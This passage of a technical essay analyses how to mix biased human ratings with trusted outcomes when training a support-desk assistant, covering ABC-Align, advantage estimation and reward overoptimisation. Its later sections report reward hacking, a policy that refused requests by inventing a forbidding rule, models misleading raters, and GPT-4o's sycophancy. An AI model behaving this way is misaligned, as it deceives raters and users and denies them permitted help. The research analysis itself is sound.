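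$$\hat g = (1-a)\,\bar g_{h,N} + a\left[\bar g_{y,n}+\frac{C}{\sigma_h^2}(\bar g_{h,N}-\bar g_{h,n})\right]$$

The square brackets contain the best unbiased estimate, whose variance is S/n. ABC-Align is therefore a weighted average of the ratings and the corrected outcomes. The ratings contribute only bias and the brackets only noise, so

$$\text{MSE}(a) = (1-a)^2B^2 + a^2\,\frac{S}{n}$$

Setting the slope to zero gives (1 − a)B² = aS/n, and therefore

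$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}, \qquad \text{MSE}(a^*) = a^*\,\frac{S}{n}$$

The same formula works for a single number like the solve rate. With unlimited ratings and 100 calls, the support desk gets the following results.

| Bias B | Best a | MSE | Equivalent number of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.00032 | 781 |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.00098 | 256 |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.00138 | 181 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.00154 | 163 |
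| Best unbiased estimate | 1 | 0.00160 | 156 |

In the last column, accepting the bias has the same effect as adding 0.25/B² outcomes to the unbiased estimate, because 1/MSE equals n/S + 1/B². That is 100 extra calls if B is 0.05 and 25 if it is 0.10, however many calls the company has already made. The gain is large for a company with 100 outcomes but negligible for one with 10,000.

These figures assume that the company knows the size of the bias. If it expects a bias of 0.05 and sets a to 0.61, but the bias is 0.10, the MSE is 0.0021, which is higher than the unbiased estimate's. The impossibility result for weighted averages applies here too, with the corrected outcomes in place of the raw ones. A gradient has many coordinates, so an overall improvement is more plausible, as in Stein's result. But ABC-Align uses one value of a for all of them, and can still increase the error in the few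 directions where ratings are badly wrong.

Lowering the MSE can also make an update more likely to have the wrong sign. In the terse-or-chatty example, the true gradient is +0.025 and B is −0.05, so the formula gives a = 0.87. Compared with the best unbiased estimate, this lowers the MSE by 13% but raises the chance of a wrong sign from about 9% to 13%. In one dimension with unlimited ratings, accepting bias reduces that chance only if the gradient estimated from ratings alone has the right sign.

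### Learning the weights during training

Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, had already worked out how to tune b during training. Their method, PP-SSL, keeps a = 1, so its gradient is unbiased for every b. The expected squared length of the gradient estimate is then the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance. Only the variance depends on b, so the algorithm can reduce noise by nudging b toward shorter gradients. It does this with AdaGrad, a rule that takes smaller steps as past slopes accumulate. Shoham and colleagues prove that learning b this way adds only a small term to the error bound they get with their best fixed value. (They restrict b to between 0 and 1, which would cost the support desk little even though its best value is 1.49.)

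In tests of PP-SSL, the teachers were wrong about one subgroup. In a synthetic regression with 20 trusted labels and 1,000 teacher labels, pooling the two did worse on that subgroup than using the trusted labels alone, while PP-SSL tended to do best there, especially when the bias was large. PP-SSL also had a clear advantage in estimating ages from photographs, where the teacher had seen few faces under 30. On house prices it did about as well as PPI++, which sets b before training. A related method, *PPI-SVRG* (2026), also uses predictions as control variates during training. The quality of the predictions affects its error floor but not its rate of convergence.

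Tuning a the same way fails, because a changes the average gradient as well as its variance. In the terse-or-chatty example, the ratings and outcomes push the update in opposing directions, so mixing them shortens the gradient by cancellation rather than by reducing noise. A controller that minimised the gradient's length would settle at a = 0.44, where the average update slightly favours chatty answers.

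Frankel and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of 2(1 − a)H, where H is the inner product of the true gradient and the bias. To estimate H, they split the trusted batch as before and take the inner product of the outcome gradient from one half and the measured bias from the other. AdaGrad then adjusts a and b together. Over T updates, the average MSE exceeds that of the best fixed pair by an amount that shrinks as 1/√T. In their experiments they also smooth the estimate of H over time, which makes it steadier, but the exact guarantee no longer holds.

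Frankel and colleagues use a different approach for GRPO because the policy generates new answers at every update. The best pair therefore keeps changing, and a controller designed to do about as well as the best fixed pair may fall behind. They instead estimate the squared bias, variances and covariance from the halves of the current batch and put them into the formula for a*. Since the weights and the gradient come from the same batch, their errors are correlated and the MSE formula no longer holds exactly. They note that using the previous batch's weights would make the formula exact again, but the weights would then lag by one round.

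When the bias is hard to measure, this plug-in rule can ignore a real bias. If the estimate of squared bias is negative, the rule replaces it with zero, which also sets *a* to zero, and the update then uses only the ratings. If the support desk used the rule to estimate the solve rate from 100 calls and the true bias was 0.05, this would happen almost a third of the time. A gradient with many coordinates should give a steadier estimate, but a lower limit on *a* would be an easy precaution.

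### Normalising each reward separately

Frankel and colleagues apply GRPO's normalisation to the trusted rewards and the teacher's rewards separately, then mix the gradients. Mixing the rewards first gives a different update, because dividing by a group's spread isn't linear.

Suppose the company averages each answer's outcome and rating with equal weight, then normalises the result within each ticket. On a ticket where some answers worked and others didn't, the outcomes vary more than the ratings and supply most of the signal. On a ticket where every answer worked, only the ratings differ, so they supply all of the signal despite their half weight. Dividing by their small spread also enlarges the differences, so a rating gap of 0.02 has as much influence as the gap between success and failure on other tickets. If the company instead normalises outcomes and ratings separately before averaging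 them, the outcomes contribute nothing on this ticket and the ratings contribute only their assigned half.

Normalising once, after summing the rewards, also discards information. With two answers to a ticket, one that wins on outcome and ties on rating gets the same score as one that wins on both, since any two different totals normalise to the same pair of values. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image captioners with several rewards, proves that this loss occurs in general when rewards are summed before normalisation. *GDPO* (2026) compares how many distinct scores the two procedures produce, and finds that the advantage of normalising separately grows with the number of answers or rewards. Both papers deal with rewards that are all part of the goal, so they don't show that a biased rating should have the extra influence that separate normalisation can give it. ABC-Align needs separate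 normalisation for a narrower reason, to make a and b mean what the formula assumes.

### Experiments with ABC-Align

Frankel and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic preferences. Each item had 20 features, the true reward was a weighted sum of them, and the teacher used slightly wrong weights. They trained on 50 trusted comparisons and 5,000 from the teacher, and repeated the experiment 25 times at each level of bias. When the teacher was accurate, ABC-Align nearly matched training on the teacher's labels alone and beat the unbiased methods. Its advantage over the unbiased methods came mostly from comparisons between items of similar quality. As the teacher got worse, the controller relied more on trusted labels.

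None of these teachers was very bad, though. The true weights have a typical length of about 4.5, and the largest error added to them has a length of 1, which changes the ranking of only about 7% of pairs. The experiment shows that the method can exploit a good teacher, but it doesn't test a teacher that would train a model in the wrong direction.

The reward model experiment used real preference data. The researchers trained only the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They kept between 1% and 10% of the human labels as trusted labels and randomly flipped some of the rest to simulate a teacher. With 1% of the labels kept and a 20% flip rate, ABC-Align chose the preferred answer in 77% of held-out pairs, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. ABC-Align was the most accurate method at every label fraction and flip rate.

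Random flips are a mild kind of error. If people prefer an answer with probability p, flipping a share ρ of the labels changes this to

$$p+\rho\,(1-2p)$$

which is closer to one half but on the same side of it whenever ρ is below one half. The teacher becomes less certain without changing its mind about which answer is better, and accuracy on pairs only measures which answer ranks higher. Frankel and colleagues call this teacher unbiased. It tests how well a method copes with noise, whereas reviewers who like chatty answers would reverse the same kinds of comparisons every time. I would also have expected simple pooling to do well in this test, since random flips largely cancel over tens of thousands of pairs, yet it fell sharply behind as the flip rate rose.

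In a second test, more relevant to human reviewers, Frankel and colleagues replaced the random flips with judgements from smaller reward models, whose errors were concentrated on features such as length and formatting. They kept 5% of the trusted labels.

| Teacher | Agreement with people | Trusted labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
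| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

In the last row, the teacher agrees with people only half the time, so its labels give no information about which answer they prefer. The theory predicts that ABC-Align should then fall back on the trusted labels, but it gains five percentage points. With 2,000 held-out pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the sampling of test pairs is unlikely to explain the gain. Differences between training runs might, but the table has no error bars. Accuracy also rises from 0.76 to 0.78 when agreement falls from 0.82 to 0.74, which suggests either that random variation is sizeable or that agreement is a poor measure of a teacher's usefulness.

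Another possibility is that the useless teacher acts as a regulariser. An untrained scoring layer may give verdicts close to 50:50, and training partly on those discourages the model from becoming too confident about a small set of labels. PP-SSL cancels the teacher's average influence, so it wouldn't get this benefit, which is consistent with it scoring the same as training on the trusted labels alone. If so, ordinary regularisation might produce the same gain without a teacher. Comparing ABC-Align with a well-regularised model trained only on trusted labels would test this.

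The researchers also compared the online controller with fixed weights, using 5% of the labels and a 10% flip rate. The best fixed mixture gave the trusted labels a weight of about 0.2 and reached an accuracy of roughly 0.69, while the controller reached 0.68. PP-SSL reached 0.67 with its best fixed setting but only 0.64 with its online rule. Shoham and colleagues had found their own rule about as good as the best fixed setting, so part of ABC-Align's lead may come from how well each controller suited this task. All of these accuracies are well below the 0.77 from the main experiment, which used fewer labels and a noisier teacher, and the paper doesn't explain why.

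Two further experiments updated the whole model. The first used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With 5% of the labels and a 10% flip rate, ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy on held-out pairs, against 69% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on trusted labels alone. Training on trusted labels alone reached 68% with six times as many labels.

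The second experiment used GRPO on grade-school mathematics. It is the closest to the support desk because the trusted signal comes from a verifier and the cheap signal from a reward model. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. ABC-Align solved 72.1% of held-out problems when the verifier scored 5% of prompts and 75.2% when it scored 30%, and PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 points behind. This is modest but encouraging evidence that the method works when the policy is changing. The evidence would be more convincing if the reward model had systematically preferred a particular kind of wrong answer.

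### One update or many

The formula for a* minimises the error of a single update, but training consists of many. If each update uses new tickets, the random errors partly cancel across updates, while the bias pushes in the same direction every time.

Suppose the company makes 100 updates with 100 new outcomes each, and the true gradient and the bias change little in between. The error of the average update is then

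$$(1-a)^2B^2 + a^2\,\frac{S}{100\,n}$$

With S/n = 0.0016 and B = 0.05 as before, the best a for the average is 0.994, compared with 0.61 for a single update. If the company kept a at 0.61, the MSE of the average would be about 24 times that of the unbiased method. Minimising the error of each update separately can therefore give a poor result for the whole run.

The paper's claimed improvement over PP-SSL relies on a fixed, fairly large step size. At that step size, the noise of each update contributes in full to the convergence bound, so reducing it is worth some bias. The appendix also gives a bound for smaller steps chosen to suit the run length T. In that bound, the noise term shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but the bias term, the average of (1 − a)²B², remains. PP-SSL has no bias term, so it has the better guarantee with enough updates and fresh labels.

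A company with only 100 outcomes can't collect new ones for every update. If it reuses the same 100 tickets, and chatty answers happened to do unusually well on them, every update contains the same error. This error comes from random sampling, but it behaves like bias within the training run because more updates don't reduce it. The right weight is therefore again roughly 0.61.

The n in the formula should therefore be the number of distinct trusted cases used in the whole run, not the size of each batch. If the company draws 10 tickets at a time from its 100, applying the formula to one batch gives a = 0.14, because it counts noise that later batches will average out. The synthetic experiment ran 2,000 updates, each on a batch of 32, with only 50 trusted labels. Frankel and colleagues' theory assumes fresh batches at every step, so it doesn't cover this case. Their good results may be partly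 due to accurate teachers, with which even a very low a does little harm.

For a fixed a, the average update is ag + (1 − a)(g + B), which is the same as training on a blended reward with weight w = 1 − a on the ratings (before GRPO's normalisation). ABC-Align treats the ratings as evidence about the goal only if a approaches 1 as outcomes accumulate. If it keeps recalculating a from batches of the same size, the reviewers' preferences stay in the objective even when outcomes are plentiful.

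### Removing the remaining bias

In an appendix, Frankel and colleagues propose to remove the remaining bias by keeping a running estimate of it, ξ, with one entry for each adjustable number in the model. After each update,

$$\xi \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\xi + \gamma\,(\bar g_{h,n}-\bar g_{y,n})$$

where γ now sets how quickly old measurements fade. The algorithm subtracts (1 − a)ξ from the gradient before changing the policy. The policy has to change much more slowly than ξ, so that the estimate can keep up with a moving bias. This is why they call the method two-timescale.

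A single batch may measure the bias too poorly to correct it, but an average over many past batches can be accurate if the bias changes slowly. Under the paper's assumptions, which include smooth losses and bounded gradient estimates, the average squared gradient falls at least as fast as T^(−1/3) when both step sizes are suited to the run length T, and the bias does not stop it from approaching zero. For one schedule of shrinking steps, the paper proves only the much slower rate of 1/log T. It reports no experiments with the method.

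With a reused sample, the remedy gives back much of what ABC-Align had gained. The running estimate then settles on the bias measured in those same tickets. If each update uses the full set, subtracting (1 − a) times this bias from the ABC gradient leaves

$$\bar g_{y,n} + b\,(\bar g_{h,N}-\bar g_{h,n})$$

which is the ordinary control variate estimate, with the usual variance floor. The choice is then between some bias from the reviewers and the full noise of the small sample. Only new outcomes can reduce both.

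### Human predictions as a value function

A similar tradeoff occurs within a single ticket. Many reinforcement learning methods use a value function V(s), which for a support ticket is the chance that the assistant will eventually solve it from its current state s. A critic usually learns this value from outcomes, but reviewers could also estimate it by reading a half-finished ticket.

The advantage of a step is how much better it is than what the assistant would normally do at that point. The simplest estimate is the change in predicted value plus any immediate reward:

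$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here γ is again the discount on future rewards. The estimate is available immediately and has little noise, but any error in the predicted value of the next state biases it. The alternative is to wait for the outcome and subtract V(s_t), which then serves only as a baseline and adds no bias.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine the two with

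$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\kappa)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\kappa)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The mixing parameter κ runs from 0 to 1. At κ = 0 the estimate uses only the next prediction, and at κ = 1 it uses the full outcome. (The usual symbol is λ, but that already stands for the weight on ratings in an average.)

Suppose a reviewer gives a ticket a 50% chance of success at the start, 60% after the assistant asks for a log file, and 80% after it sends a friendly fix. The assistant closes the ticket, and the follow-up call reveals that the fix failed. With γ = 1, the steps get these advantages:

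| Step | κ = 0 | κ = 0.9 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for log file | +0.10 | −0.37 | −0.50 |
| Send friendly fix | +0.20 | −0.52 | −0.60 |
| Close ticket | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

At κ = 0, the friendly fix gets credit because the reviewer liked it, and closing the ticket gets all the blame. At κ = 1, the failure counts against every step, including a request for a log file that may have been sensible. Over many tickets, those unfair penalties average out because sensible requests lead to success more often, but the undeserved credit for friendly fixes does not average out.

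If the reviewer overrates the ticket's chances after the fix by e, that prediction raises the fix's advantage by e through the first term and lowers it by κe through the second. The resulting bias is (1 − κ)e, which has the same form as the (1 − a)B in ABC-Align. If the assistant has made the same choice m times, and the outcome has variance v, the best setting for this step is

$$\kappa^* = \frac{e^2}{e^2+v/m}$$

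With e = 0.20 and v = 0.25, κ* is 0.14 for one ticket, 0.94 for 100 and 0.999 for 10,000. The company should rely mainly on its reviewers' ratings early on and give outcomes more weight as they accumulate.

Experiments on simulated robots show the same pattern, although their value functions come from learned critics. Schulman and colleagues got the best results with κ between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for teaching a two-legged robot to walk. They found that κ = 0 caused too much bias. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) reports that lower values of κ gave faster progress at first, but higher values gave better final performance.

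The right κ also depends on the number of steps. If D steps remain and γ = 1, the outcome has a weight of κ^(D−1), and predictions about later states share the rest. A value of 0.95, which Lambert describes as a common default for language models, gives the outcome 90% of the weight in a three-step ticket. But many methods count every token as a step, and over 1,000 tokens the same value gives the outcome almost no weight at the first token.

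*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) tested this in language model training. With κ = 0.99, the model fitted the training set fastest, but its validation score declined markedly. Setting κ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed training. The best compromise was to adjust κ to each answer's length L:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

This length adjustment keeps the outcome's weight on the first token at about e^(−1/α), where e is the mathematical constant, whatever the answer's length. At the preferred α of 0.4, that weight is about 8%. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes the same adjustment as a way to keep reliance on the critic from growing as answers get longer. *Le Critique* (2026) compares κ = 1 with κ = 0.999888. The lower value leaves the outcome about 40% of the weight over 8,192 tokens. The paper warns that small changes in κ matter just below 1, and that coarse searches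 can miss this narrow range.

These results may not transfer directly to human predictions, because a critic can improve as outcomes arrive, while reviewers' predictions and a model trained only to imitate them do not. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) proposes training the critic and the policy with different values of κ, so that the critic can learn from full outcomes at κ = 1 while the policy uses a lower value to reduce noise.

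A reward model trained on ratings of finished answers is also a poor substitute for a value function. *VAPO* (2025) attributes failures in long reasoning tasks, including collapsed answer lengths, to starting the critic from a reward model, which was trained for a different purpose. It instead trains the critic on actual outcomes from a fixed policy before updating the policy. A company using human predictions should ask reviewers to estimate each half-finished ticket's chance of success, then compare those estimates with the outcomes.

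*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) goes further and treats a person's feedback as the advantage itself, which leaves no outcome term to correct it. If people predict values instead, the company can still raise κ. *Le Critique* suggests adapting κ to the critic's accuracy as future work. The company could do this for reviewers by measuring their accuracy on doubly scored tickets.

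## How a fixed weight on ratings changes what the agent pursues

Suppose the assistant can answer a certain kind of ticket in two ways. A terse fix solves the problem 60% of the time, and reviewers give it an average rating of 0.40. A warm reply solves it 50% of the time and gets 0.80. The company trains the assistant on a blend of the two signals, with a reward weight w on the ratings:

$$R_w = (1-w)\cdot\text{outcome} + w\cdot\text{rating}$$

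The terse fix then earns an average reward of 0.60 − 0.20w, and the warm reply earns 0.50 + 0.30w. These are equal at w = 0.2. Above that, the best policy under the blended reward is to always send the warm reply, which solves 10 fewer tickets per 100 than the terse fix.

Collecting more outcomes doesn't help, because at w = 0.3 the warm reply is worth 0.59 and the terse fix 0.54. But the best estimation weight λ falls toward zero as outcomes accumulate. The table compares the two weights, assuming the company has plenty of ratings, knows the size of their bias, and always picks the style with the higher estimate.

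| Outcomes per style | Estimation weight λ | Chance of picking the terse fix with λ | Chance with a fixed w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.22 | 48% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 80% | 24% |
| 500 | 0.004 | 99.9% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 0.0004 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

With seven outcomes per style, the reviewers' preference slightly outweighs the evidence from the phone calls. More outcomes will correct this mistake under the estimation weight, but not under the reward weight.

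If one action leads on outcomes by Δy and trails on ratings by Δh, the blend reverses the choice once

$$w > \frac{\Delta_y}{\Delta_y+\Delta_h}$$

In this example, the threshold for w is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The threshold depends on the rating scale. If reviewers rated from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, Δh would be 2.0 and the threshold would fall to about 0.05, so a weight of 0.1, harmless on the original scale, would become harmful. The threshold also differs between pairs of actions. A very small w can reverse the ranking of two fixes whose solve rates differ by only one percentage point, although the company then loses little.

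### How much a fixed weight can cost

There is a simple limit on the loss. Let J(π) be the solve rate under policy π and J̃(π) the blended objective. Let π\* be the best policy for J and π̃ the best for J̃. If the two objectives differ by at most ε for every policy, then

$$J(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\;\tilde J(\tilde\pi)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\tilde J(\pi^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-2\varepsilon$$

The outer steps use the assumption about ε, and the middle step holds because no policy scores higher than π̃ on the blend. So π̃ loses at most 2ε. If training ends with a policy that scores δ below π̃ on the blend, the loss is at most 2ε + δ.

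With a blended reward, the objectives differ by w times the gap between the average rating and the solve rate. That gap runs from −0.20 if every reply is terse to +0.30 if every reply is warm. Adding a constant to the blend doesn't change which policy is best, so the company can centre this range on zero. The objectives then differ by at most ε = 0.25w, and the maximum loss is 0.5w. When w is below 0.2, this is less than the 0.10 lost by switching completely to warm replies, so the bound rules out that switch. At w = 0.2, the two styles tie on the blended reward, and the all-warm policy loses the full 0.10. This loss equals the bound, so no smaller bound could hold in general.

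The condition "for every policy" is hard to check, because a company usually knows how far its ratings are from outcomes only for the replies its assistant currently writes. The bound also weakens when reviewers rate every step. Timor and colleagues show that if each step's reward is wrong by at most e, the discounted return is wrong by at most e/(1 − γ). With e = 0.03 and γ = 0.95, the return could be wrong by 0.6 and the possible loss is 1.2, more than the value of a solved ticket. Such bounds can be very pessimistic. In 525 numerical tests, the actual error was typically about 65 times smaller than Timor and colleagues' full bound, which also covers errors in a simulated environment.

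Their result that averaging more attempts removes noise but not systematic reward error also applies to the blend. If the assistant uses each style half the time, the true policy gradient is +0.025, toward terse fixes, but the blended reward at w = 0.3 gives −0.0125, away from them. The squared bias is 0.0014. Noise adds about 0.0003 to the squared error with 100 attempts and 0.000003 with 10,000, at which point almost all the error is bias.

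Timor and colleagues also work out when to pay for more careful ratings. The best ratings are worth buying if the noise variance falls faster than the cost per attempt rises. If it falls more slowly, it is better to buy the cheapest ratings and make more attempts. But this analysis assumes that errors average zero, so it would make a cheap, consistent but biased reviewer seem like good value.

### When the change is wanted

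So far we have treated the preference for warm replies as an error. If the company also wants customers to feel well treated, which the recorded outcome doesn't measure, then the weight w reflects part of the company's goal, and the company wants the resulting change in behaviour.

A reward weight sets an exchange rate between ratings and solved tickets. One full point of rating is worth w/(1 − w) solved tickets, which is 0.25 at w = 0.2 and 0.43 at w = 0.3. The warm reply's rating is 0.40 higher, so at w = 0.3 the company is treating the warmth as worth 0.17 of a solved ticket, more than the 0.10 it gives up. A manager can judge whether that exchange seems reasonable, which is hard to do from the weight alone.

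Some evidence suggests that users notice things that automatic scores miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions of flawed answers written with and without the user's feedback. The revisions without feedback fixed the flaw less often, yet a language model acting as judge preferred them when a large model did the revising. On data from real users, it also preferred them when a small model did. Replacing the users' feedback with the judge's verdict would therefore have lost useful information. This is a good reason to distrust a model's verdict as an outcome, but only a weak reason to favor user feedback over a direct check that the login works.

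Even a company that values warmth shouldn't use the raw ratings to measure it, because some of the 0.40 lead may come from reviewers who wrongly believed that the warm reply had fixed the problem. The company could instead tell reviewers the outcome and then ask how well the assistant treated the customer. Suppose the ratings become 0.55 for terse fixes and 0.65 for warm replies. The weight above which the agent favours warm replies then rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A company that wants to give treatment a weight of 0.3 should therefore prefer the terse fix, but at that weight the original ratings would have led the agent to favour the warm reply.

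### Why optimisation enlarges the bias

Suppose the assistant drafts 16 replies to a ticket and sends the one with the highest predicted rating, a method known as best-of-n sampling. True quality and prediction error each have a standard deviation of 0.10 across drafts, and the errors average zero and are unrelated to quality. The chosen draft's predicted rating will typically be 0.25 above average, but about half of that will be prediction error. The predictions are unbiased over all drafts, but the chosen draft is overrated because drafts with positive errors are more likely to be chosen. With 1,000 drafts, the overrating grows from about 0.125 to about 0.23.

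Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If the score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed, then

$$E[X\mid \text{score}] = E[X] + \big(\text{score}-E[\text{score}]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

Under these assumptions, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so picking the answer with the top score still improves expected quality, though by less than the score increases. A fall in true quality must therefore have another cause, which Gao and colleagues think is mainly that training moves the policy toward answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

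The two-style example shows how a bias can grow even when reviewers' standards stay the same. Suppose the assistant starts with 60% terse fixes and 40% warm replies. The solve rate and the average rating are both 0.56, so the measured average bias is zero. Training on the blend with w = 0.3 then makes the assistant write only warm replies. The average rating rises to 0.80 and the solve rate falls to 0.50, so the bias is now 0.30. The original measurement was correct, but only for the original mix of replies.

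Training can also lead the agent to replies that nobody had rated. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping. In the support desk's case, the assistant might learn to promise a call from an engineer, which sounds excellent but which the company can't provide.

### Experiments with a proxy and a reference reward

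To measure this directly, researchers need a reference score for every answer that training produces, and people are too expensive to provide one. Gao and colleagues therefore let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human raters. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising while the reference score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from where they started, the reference score followed

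$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α sets the early gain and β how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/(2β), and beyond twice that distance the answers are worse than before optimisation. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

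Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy acted like early stopping and didn't improve the reference score achievable at a given distance from that policy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

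$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation has nothing left to learn from the data. The logarithm makes data a weak remedy. Going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reference model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reference score, compared with 80.3% for growth with the square root of M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results support very slow growth more firmly than the formula's exact form. The labels were either correct according to the reference model or randomly noisy, so the results don't cover a consistent preference like the one for warm replies.

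A proxy that agrees closely with the reference on a fixed test set can still fail in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained language models of up to 14 billion parameters to imitate the scores of a much larger reference judge. The 14-billion-parameter imitator's agreement with the reference judge was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Policies trained against such imitators mostly reached the imitator's top score of 9, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger imitators raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

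When the training judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, the larger judge's scores kept rising too, but one policy had learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. The researchers found this in all of the roughly 100 examples they inspected, yet the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing test with a different judge. A second, better judge therefore can't substitute for an outcome, because both judges can share the same weakness.

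Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, and gave correctness no weight. The reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while accuracy, measured against known correct answers, fell from 50% to 7%. Most of the fall came from answers that never reached a yes or no, as the share with a properly stated verdict dropped from 90% to 11%. The reward favored answers longer than the length limit allowed, so the model filled the space and was cut off before the verdict, which came last. This is the extreme case of w = 1 with a crude handmade rating. Human ratings would be less crude, but a reviewer skimming long legal answers might reward the same features.

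One possible remedy is to optimise more cautiously. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) considers every reward within a chosen distance of the learned one. Its method compares each policy with the best policy for each of these rewards, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The method's reference score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 0.79 for a more pessimistic method that maximises the worst-case reward itself. However, a developer can stop at the peak only by measuring the reference reward during training.

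The method also cannot detect which answers the raters wrongly favour. For the support desk, the ratings are 0.20 too low for terse fixes and 0.30 too high for warm replies, a total error of 0.50. If the company allowed for an error of exactly that size and used the ratings as its reward, the formula of Wang and colleagues would make the assistant hedge in the wrong direction, sending warm replies 90% of the time.

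### Models that learn to mislead their raters

In the two-style example the reviewers' standards stay fixed, but a trained model might also make its answers harder to judge, which would make the raters less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect. People judged the models' answers before and after the models were trained with rewards meant to imitate human approval. They had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading-comprehension question and ten minutes to judge a program.

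| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of them. According to Wen and colleagues, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

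These numbers are in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report bugs in the code that they say made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They did not rerun the other settings, so they have not refuted the claim there. The programming result has a further weakness. The model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which gave it a direct incentive to write programs that passed easy tests and failed hard ones.

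This evidence is too weak to justify planning around a 15-point rise in rater error. But regardless of the experiment, if reviewers approve a wrong answer more often when it is persuasive, a reward that includes their approval gives the agent an incentive to be persuasive. A company can check whether this is happening by comparing reviewers' errors on tickets from the old and new versions of its assistant, without telling them which version wrote each answer.

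### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model sycophantic: it tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

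The model's training combined several reward signals, for whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. OpenAI writes that the signals "and their relative weighting" shape the resulting behaviour. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

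The same thing can happen at the support desk without anyone deciding to care less about outcomes. Suppose outcomes are the only reward, with a weight of 1, and the company adds ratings with a weight of 0.3. Ratings then make up 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23, of the total weight, which is above the threshold of 0.2 at which the assistant switches to warm replies.

The tests before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on release tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, based on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those measures are similar to the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please users could be expected to do well on them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive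 user results, a decision it later called wrong.

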